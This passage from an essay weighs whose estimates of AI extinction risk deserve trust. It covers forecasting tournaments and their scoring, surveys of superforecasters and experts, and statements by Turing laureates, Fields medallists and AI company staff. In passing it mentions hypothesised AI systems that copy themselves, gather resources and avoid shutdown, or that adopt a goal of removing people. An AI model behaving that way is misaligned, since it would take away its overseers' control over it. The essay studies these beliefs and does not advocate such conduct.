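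The results also can't show whether the audience learned something true or merely heard a persuasive speaker. No comparison group heard a sceptic, and people may have felt pressure to agree with what they had just been told, although they answered anonymously. The newcomers became more confident as well as more worried, gaining 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. The speaker and the moderator of the conversation wrote up the results themselves.

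The same large language model can answer a question with different amounts of reasoning, so the effect of longer thinking can be tested without selection effects. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, more reasoning made no significant difference to the models' estimates, although the most intensive setting raised the upper end of their uncertainty ranges by 2.7 points compared with the medium one. This doesn't support the idea that thinking longer leads to a higher estimate, but it is at best weak evidence about human reflection, because the models were trained on much of what people have written on both sides.

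### Who sets the examination

The dispute between Herd and Arepo was partly about these facts and partly about who is entitled to judge them. Herd saw a "very high correlation between misunderstanding the state of play, and optimism". He thought superforecasters, for example, must have missed important points to arrive at such low estimates. In his view, nobody knows how hard alignment is, and a person who hasn't understood the arguments in detail and answered them has no right to be confident that things will go well.

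Arepo called this special pleading. He thought Herd was treating the case for doom as too complicated for sceptics' opinions to count until they had absorbed a large and vaguely defined literature, while also counting the lack of a single decisive rebuttal in its favour. Arepo thought the burden should fall on those arguing for extinction, because their argument needs many separate premises and fails if any of them is false. He listed nine, including instrumental convergence, continued exponential progress, and an AI that becomes dangerous too quickly or stealthily for anyone to shut it down. He said he weakly believed most of them. If nine independent premises each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.6⁹, or about 1%.

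That calculation underestimates the probability of extinction if the premises tend to be true together, or if there are other routes to the same outcome. Two of Arepo's nine premises are also open to challenge because they require AI to develop malevolent goals. The usual argument from instrumental convergence requires only that humans be in the way of a machine pursuing some harmless-sounding goal. Herd could fairly say that this is the kind of misunderstanding he had in mind. Arepo could answer that someone who already believes in the risk chose the test of understanding and judged that he had failed it.

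The same argument had come up in an older discussion on LessWrong, a related forum. One commenter said he paid attention to people's opinions on the future only once they had shown they could "reason seriously about weird futures", and that he knew of nobody who had done so and still put the risk below about 10%. Another named people who he thought met that standard but gave lower estimates, including MacAskill and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. He added that a thoughtful person who finds the danger remote has no reason to show that they can discuss it well. He had never shown that he could reason seriously about tax policy, for example, because he thought other things mattered more. Someone who believed tax policy was overwhelmingly important could dismiss his priorities on the same grounds.

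This filter can work even on people who start reading with an open mind. Suppose 1,000 people begin a long argument with five stages, and at each stage 30% of those still reading find a step they can't accept and stop. Only 168 reach the end, all of them convinced. Among people who have read the whole argument, agreement is unanimous, although 83% of those who began it rejected it. Some of the 832 who stopped may have misunderstood something that a later stage would have cleared up, while others may have found a real flaw.

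Knowledge of the arguments still has some value as a measure. A person who rejects an argument after stating it correctly deserves more attention than one who rejects a caricature, and the same goes for people who accept it. To measure understanding separately from agreement, one could ask sceptics to write out the case for worrying about extinction and worried specialists to write out the case against. Each side would then mark the other's attempts without knowing who wrote them.

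Field's familiarity questions meet part of this standard, since respondents could say they knew an idea well and still reject what it implies. Some apparently did, as 29% of those who knew instrumental convergence (between five and seven people) expected AI to remain a tool without goals. These are the informed sceptics whom Herd believed to be rare. But all four safety terms came from reviews of the AI safety literature, not from its critics. A respondent could get full marks for knowing about coherent extrapolated volition without being able to state a good objection to the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

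## Forecasting record as a measure of credibility

A forecasting record is easier to mark fairly than a test on the AI safety literature. The examiner's opinion of instrumental convergence doesn't affect whether a government fell or a price doubled by a certain date, and sceptics and worried specialists can answer the same questions. Some people therefore propose giving most weight to those whose past predictions came true, even on extinction.

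People who are more credible by this measure seem to worry less. In 2022, forecasters with excellent records put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about an eighth of AI experts' estimate. But events since then have weakened the case for trusting the forecasters over the experts because of their records.

### Scoring a forecast

Superforecasters got their name from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The team won a forecasting contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, it recruited thousands of volunteers online and each year named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. The questions were mostly about world events over the next two years or less.

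The contest used the original Brier score, which measures error, so lower scores are better. For each possible answer, the scorer takes the probability the forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if that answer turned out to be right or 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a government will fall this year and a 30% chance that it will survive. If it falls, the score is:

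(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

If it survives, the score is 0.98. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 2, and one who says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens.

Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect worse scores. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an average score of 0.42 by saying so, but a worse 0.6 by claiming to be certain it will happen. A single score means little, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, so people compare forecasters by their averages over many questions.

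### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams over three more stages, writing out their reasons and revising their forecasts. Later teams included both superforecasters and experts. The institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments.

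"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" included any fall in world population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes, and the institute later published the AI figures separately.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
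| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of catastrophe was about twice the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction was six times as high. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about how hard it is to kill nearly everyone. Teams with low estimates argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people on small islands or in remote forests. A forecaster who accepts that argument can give extinction a very low probability and still expect AI to be extremely dangerous.

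The superforecasters did take AI seriously. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did.

Opinions varied widely around these medians. One participant put extinction from AI at 22%, while another reportedly believed that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so some of the variation must reflect how fragile people think the world is in general, rather than their views about AI specifically.

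Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite the prizes. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check a forecast for decades. Participants also blamed the number of questions, 59, and the difficulty many of them had arguing through written comments with people they didn't know. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, said that many of his colleagues thought recent progress in AI was hype and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

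The experts were not representative of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes McCluskey as saying he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. Selection probably explains some of the gap, but perhaps not most of it. The median in Grace's survey of ordinary AI researchers was 5%, much closer to the experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%, even though the survey figure included permanent disempowerment.

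### Scoring forecasts for 2100

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast about 2100 yet, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts and earned more the closer they came. In both groups, participants who were better at this gave lower probabilities of extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at about 0.09%, a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

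The superforecasters scored higher than the experts at predicting other people's answers. This would matter a great deal if that skill were a good sign of skill at predicting the future. There is evidence of a link for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds for long-range ones. The superforecasters' higher scores also came entirely from predicting each other, and many of them had been discussing forecasts with one another for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers.

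Reciprocal scoring also favours people whose own views are common. Participants who assume that others think roughly as they do will score well if their views are near the middle of the group and badly if they are not, regardless of whether those views are right. Karger and Rosenberg's team found this kind of error among the strongest believers in AI risk, who overestimated how much risk other participants saw. It isn't clear that misjudging other people's views makes their own estimates of AI risk less reliable.

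### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions had deadlines within three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 of 172 questions to have known answers. Several concerned AI, and the institute gives both groups' forecasts for four of those. Three were about benchmarks (MATH for mathematics problems, MMLU for knowledge of many subjects and QuALITY for understanding long texts), and the fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

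| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on all four questions. If the Olympiad is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% would get a Brier score of 1.91 and the experts' 8.6% would get 1.67. Both are worse than the 0.5 that someone who knew nothing about AI would have scored by saying 50%.

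The superforecasters have done poorly on later AI questions too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself.

The experts' smaller errors about AI may reflect high expectations of technology rather than a better understanding of their subject. In both AI and climate, experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year,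 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' view of extinction on the grounds that they forecast better. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which suggests that accuracy wasn't all luck.

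The institute then divided individual participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the comparison gave no evidence that better forecasters worried less.

This is the most direct test so far of forecasting record as a measure of credibility. It supports neither side, though it can't rule out a weak relationship. With 100 to 169 people, a correlation weaker than roughly 0.15 to 0.2 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. Scores based on 38 questions also depend a good deal on luck, which would make any real relationship look weaker. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

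The answer also depends on which successful forecasters one asks. Alexander notes that in summer 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' 9%. Samotsvety, the group Lifland trusts more than superforecasters as a whole, also gave higher estimates for AI. Metaculus and Samotsvety both have strong records. Alexander suspects that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such risks, so self-selection affects forecasters as well as AI safety specialists.

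### Concerned and sceptical forecasters together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find out why the two sides had not come closer. It chose 22 people who disagreed strongly. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and talking to each other, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

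Participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little influence on even this small drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

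Ignorance doesn't explain the disagreement well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately. The superforecasters had spent about 80 hours on the subject and could state the case for worrying, so Seth Herd's view that they must have missed important points is hard to maintain, though they may still have judged that case badly.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate about tenfold, to around 1%, but they thought the chance of such a finding was only about 1%. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group somewhat. On average, participants expected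 the answer to narrow a typical gap in estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

So even a complete record of forecasts up to 2030 may not resolve most of the disagreement. The groups agreed about much of what would happen after that date. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also thought AI was similarly likely to cause at least one of several terrible outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The median probabilities were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

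The two groups disagreed mainly about when this might happen. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after more intelligent humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

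The label "sceptic" can therefore mislead. One member of that group wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A politician who heard only that the best forecasters put the danger at 0.12% might not guess that these forecasters thought AI deserved a serious response.

### Forecasts in 2026

Most of these forecasts predate the systems that people now argue about. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides more recent forecasts from over 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public.

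The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

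| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high. Panelists explained that faster progress would give governments and society less time to adapt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, when no scenario was specified, the experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These are not probabilities of extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

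The same survey also covered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Here the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, with a median forecast of 70% compared with 62%. The public's forecast was 35%.

Superforecasters also no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's overall importance by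 about twice as much as the experts had.

The superforecasters deserve credit for changing their minds after doing badly on AI questions. The change also means that their 2022 estimate of extinction risk may be out of date, though probably not because of timelines alone. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the two groups agreed on when AGI would arrive, their estimates of extinction risk would still differ by a factor of six.

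Expecting powerful AI earlier doesn't seem to have made superforecasters gloomy either. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. They can expect powerful AI soon, a serious accident at some point and a good outcome overall without contradicting themselves.

### Short questions and rare disasters

Superforecasters earned their title on questions about the near future, when most things stay roughly as they are. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Someone who has learned to expect little change will do well on such questions and will also think extinction unlikely.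 But that person would probably think so even if the danger were large, so their opinion is weak evidence that the danger is small.

Before the tournament, its organisers warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding extinction by AI by 2100, and the experts gave it 97%. Even if humanity survives to that date, the odds that the superforecasters had the better estimate will rise by less than 3%.

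Rare events cause a more general problem with scoring. Suppose two forecasters assess a series of possible disasters, each with a true probability of 2%. One always says 2% and the other always says 0%. Each time no disaster happens, the accurate forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.0008 and the other gets a perfect 0. After 30 such questions, there is a 55% chance that no disaster has happened, in which case the forecaster who always says 0% has the better record.

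Even a disaster separates the two scores only a little, adding 1.92 to the accurate forecaster's score and 2 to the other's. If two disasters happen in 100 questions, the totals are 3.92 and 4.00, so the forecaster who called both disasters impossible finishes just slightly behind. Other scoring rules penalize this error more heavily. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, imposes an infinite penalty when something a forecaster called impossible happens.

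People who trust track records can reasonably reply that forecasters don't need to live through an extinction to show that they can judge small risks. They can show it with forecasts of coups, epidemics, bank failures and industrial accidents. If they are well calibrated, about 2% of the events to which they give a 2% chance should happen. Enough questions can distinguish a careful forecaster from one who underestimates the risks. If 150 independent events each have a true probability of 2%, there is only a 5% chance that none happens. A forecaster who had given each event a 0.1% chance would expect three or more to happen in only about one in 2,000 such series.

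Few people have such a record, however, because it requires well over a hundred forecasts of unlikely and unrelated events. Only 38 of the tournament's questions, counting every kind, have answers so far.

Such a record might also show little about how well someone can forecast the effects of AI. A good forecaster can estimate the chance of a coup or an epidemic by starting from how often they have happened and adjusting that figure. Alexander noticed that superforecasters and experts in the tournament gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as with the number of international health emergencies. They disagreed more about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered disease or a disaster caused by AI. A long record of forecasting events with precedents would therefore test a skill that both groups seem to share, and might not help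 anyone decide which group to trust on extinction.

The same uncertainty applies to AI forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers need to learn how much worse they do on other kinds. If track record alone determined credibility, some of the most credible opinions about AI risk would come from AI systems. They could build a record on rare events much faster than people can, because they can forecast thousands at once, but only for events that somebody could check afterwards.

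## Scientific eminence and work at leading AI companies

Most people hear about extinction risk from famous scientists and the staff of AI companies, not from forecasters. Listeners trust the scientists because they are leaders in a difficult field, and the staff because they have used systthat nobody outside the companies has seen. Scientific eminence and employment at an AI company are harder to test as measures of credibility than citations or forecasts, because so few people qualify.

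### Three winners of one prize

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Current AI depends on this method of training many-layered neural networks.

Hinton is the most outspoken of the three. He told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that AI has a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). A month earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he told the BBC that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate and 1% would be silly, but that nobody really knows how to work it out. He also said in that interview that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thinks it may be ten or less. His estimate of the probability has changed much less than his timeline, since in 2023 he was already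 talking of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's 10–20% figure rests on no research, and that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist came up with it. Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction. He gives a number to convey that the risk is serious, just as a 10% chance of rolling over would be enough to make someone refuse to get into a car. People who cite his figure as an expert's measurement are claiming more for it than he does. His argument for the risk is separate from the number. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that AI systems could develop a goal of getting rid of people without any human intending it, because of subgoals they adopt while pursuing something else. This is a version of instrumental convergence, and its strength as an argument doesn't depend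 on Hinton's eminence.

Bengio gave his 20% estimate in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as his estimate of the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", which is broader than extinction. LeCun, the least worried of the three, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build safe objectives into the systems that replace them.

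A difference in eminence can't explain why Hinton and Bengio are more worried than LeCun, since all three won the same prize for closely related work. The two worried laureates also have more citations than LeCun, but with only three people, they would take the top two places by chance one time in three.

### What the signatories of 2023 agreed to

Hinton and Bengio are the first two signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The one-sentence statement reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

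Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people who worked in AI had signed the statement by the day it was published, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists and noted that the signatories also included the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. It also mentioned that no leaders from Meta, where LeCun then worked, had signed.

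The statement contains no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it sincerely. Even a 1% chance of losing everybody deserves attention. Some people could also take the risk seriously but refuse to sign because they disliked the emphasis. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded the day the statement came out with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that the greatest dangers of technology have come from the people who control it. A week later *Existential Risk?*, a letter in machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter, expressed great respect for some of the signatories but doubt that the danger was realistic.

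### The mathematicians arrive

In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. A week later BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) reported that he was leaving to join OpenAI. In September he co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which has no ties to any company.

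Gowers says Tsimerman made the move because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone, but also because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoys. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman says he expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students.

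He was concerned about AI before he won the medal. His concern had been growing for a decade, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026), and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all of humanity. The medal gave him a much larger audience but no new knowledge of AI.

Seven weeks later, 25 other Fields medallists published a letter titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medallists used "misalignment" to mean that AI companies and mathematicians have different goals. In AI safety, the word means that an AI system has the wrong goals, so the title could easily mislead someone looking for evidence about extinction.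 Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026) explains that OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems three days before the letter, and that the medallists feared mass-produced proofs would damage human understanding of mathematics. They also saw this as part of a wider problem for other professions and for society.

Neither Tsimerman nor Gowers signed the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but not that solving problems is merely a means to understanding. The letter isn't about extinction, so signing it doesn't show that the 25 medallists worry about extinction, and a count of its signatories would omit the one medallist who changed careers over that worry.

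Eminence in mathematics plausibly transfers to this question in part. Mathematicians are used to following long arguments and noticing invalid steps, and Tsimerman says they are comfortable working on problems where nobody has the right ideas yet. They are also well placed to judge how good AI has become at mathematics, so his two-year forecast deserves some respect.

But most of the dispute about extinction is over premises, such as what goals a very capable system would have, whether people could still switch it off, and how companies and governments would react to a warning sign. A mathematician can show that a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing whether any of them is true. Gowers, for example, already had a Fields Medal when he had his unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky. His main argument there was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill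 anybody. He changed his mind by reading, and now counts this among the elementary objections.

*We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) recommends mathematics as a precise and rigorous way to understand the theory behind a technology. Tsimerman wants to recruit mathematicians to prove that complex AI systems will not behave in unintended ways, and his case doesn't depend on their being good judges of the risk. An engineer can strengthen a bridge against earthquakes without being able to say how likely an earthquake is. Gowers joined the institute's scientific advisory panel for much the same reason. He is less worried than Tsimerman, but if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that would save more than eight million lives on average.

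### What company employees have said

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that once AI systems automate AI research, progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that progress. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and, this time, Meta AI.

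The statement doesn't mention extinction. It also doesn't call for a slowdown now, only for making one possible. Many people expect losing control of AI to lead to extinction, but a signatory might think that people would regain control, or that the harm would be limited. The personal comments under the statement differ a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that people must coordinate "to survive", while Laura Weidinger of Google says only that if AI proves as transformational as electricity, society should introduce it with some care.

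Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, was far more direct when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who choose their words carefully for the press express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of a more than 10% risk of extinction within ten years in a post supporting Coxon. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. Other insiders who spoke up that week did not estimate the risk of extinction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on growing its models at full speed for much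 longer. His colleague Dean Ball thought a real loss of control was "entirely possible". One estimate of extinction risk and two warnings about control are weak evidence of what people inside the companies believe.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

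That is a large majority of an unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on subjects that included self-improving AI, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who study a topic, or are recommended for having thought hard about it, are likely to consider it important. The participants also talked about other concerns more than extinction. Eighteen said that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, and 17 feared that institutions and human understanding would not keep up, but a person can hold both views without expecting human extinction.

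The interviews are more useful for explaining why company researchers and academics differ. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while the academics more often saw obstacles. One participant said this was because people inside the companies had seen one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Any of these would produce the divide, and 25 interviews can't show how much each one contributes.

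Grace's 2023 survey found identical medians for universities and industry, but this doesn't settle the question either, because "industry" covered companies of every kind. If inside knowledge at five or six of them affected their employees' answers, the industry median could easily fail to show it.

### Why a list of signatures can't show a correlation

Supporters of these statements tend to point to how distinguished the signatories are. But finding out whether distinguished people are more worried would require comparing the share of them who signed with the share of others who did.

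Suppose a statement carries the names of 100 professors and 100 students. The same list could have come about in either of these ways:

| Who received the invitation | Professors who signed | Students who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 professors and 1,000 students | 50% | 10% |
| 1,000 professors and 200 students | 10% | 50% |

Professors look much keener to sign than students in the top row, and much less keen in the bottom row. Readers of the finished statement can't tell which row applies, because organisers seldom name the people who declined.

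People who were never asked to sign are missing too, and they may be the majority. Organisers usually start with people they know or people whose names will impress a newspaper, so the list fills with eminent and sympathetic signatories, whatever their colleagues think. Even ignoring an invitation is weak evidence of what a person believes. If a worried employee has a 20% chance of signing a warning and an unworried one has a 5% chance, a signature makes the odds that an employee is worried four times as high. The absence of a signature only multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84. The thousands of employees who didn't sign *Pacing the Frontier* therefore can't be counted as either sceptical or worried.

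The 1,171 signatures are also not all independent judgements. Most of the researchers in Field's interviews said that their colleagues thought much as they did. Colleagues read the same internal reports and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

### How climate researchers were compared

A better design already exists in climate science. *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg et al., 2010) collected the names of 1,372 climate researchers who had taken a public position. It classified the 903 who had contributed to the main United Nations climate assessment or signed statements supporting its conclusions as convinced that human emissions had caused most of the recent warming. It classified the 472 who had signed statements of dissent as unconvinced. Three people were in both groups.

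Next came the credentials. Anderegg's team counted each person's publications on climate and looked up the citations of their four best-cited papers. About 80% of the unconvinced had fewer than 20 climate publications, against about 10% of the convinced. The team set a minimum of 20, which left 908 people, and compared the two sides again:

| Researchers with at least 20 climate publications | Convinced | Unconvinced |
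|---|---|---|
| Mean number of climate publications | 119 | 60 |
| Median number of climate publications | 84 | 34 |
| Mean citations of their top papers | 172 | 105 |

The famous result is that 97–98% of the most published researchers were convinced. On its own, that percentage reflects the size of the two camps as much as their quality. Roughly a tenth of the 908 researchers were unconvinced, so if publishing had nothing to do with opinion, about 20 of the 200 most published should have been unconvinced, but only five were. A list of signatories can't provide this kind of comparison.

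Critics replied in the same journal. Lawrence Bodenstein argued that publication counts are a poor measure of expertise, and that members of a large majority will cite one another and so collect more citations. Saffron O'Neill and Maxwell Boykoff objected to grouping different kinds of doubt under labels such as "sceptic" and "denier". Outside the journal, some feared that sorting named scientists by opinion would create a blacklist.

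The choice of lists is another weakness. Many of the convinced researchers were in the sample because they had contributed to a scientific assessment, which recruits people for their expertise, whereas anyone could sign a letter of dissent. That difference alone would have produced some of the gap in publications.

Nobody seems to have done a study like this on AI researchers. MacDonald's ranking uses the same idea but covers only twelve people. A larger version could take some of its names from the 2023 extinction statement, for the worried side, and from an open letter published the same summer, for the other. In that letter, organised by BCS, the British professional body for computing, more than 1,300 people called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. The comparison would still favour whichever organisers had recruited the more famous signatories. A better study would start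 with everyone who published at the leading conferences, as Grace's team did, and search for each person's public statements. People who hadn't seen the citation counts would then classify the statements, and the study would report researchers who had made none as a separate group, probably by far the largest.

Deciding which publications to count is harder. Anderegg's team could count papers on climate because both sides wrote them, but few sceptics publish on extinction from AI.

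### Interests on both sides

Each side tends to attribute the other's opinions to self-interest. Huang sells the chips that AI companies run on, and would lose a great deal if governments restricted them because of Hinton's figure. Employees who own shares in an AI company have a similar stake, and anyone who fears regulation has a reason to call the danger remote.

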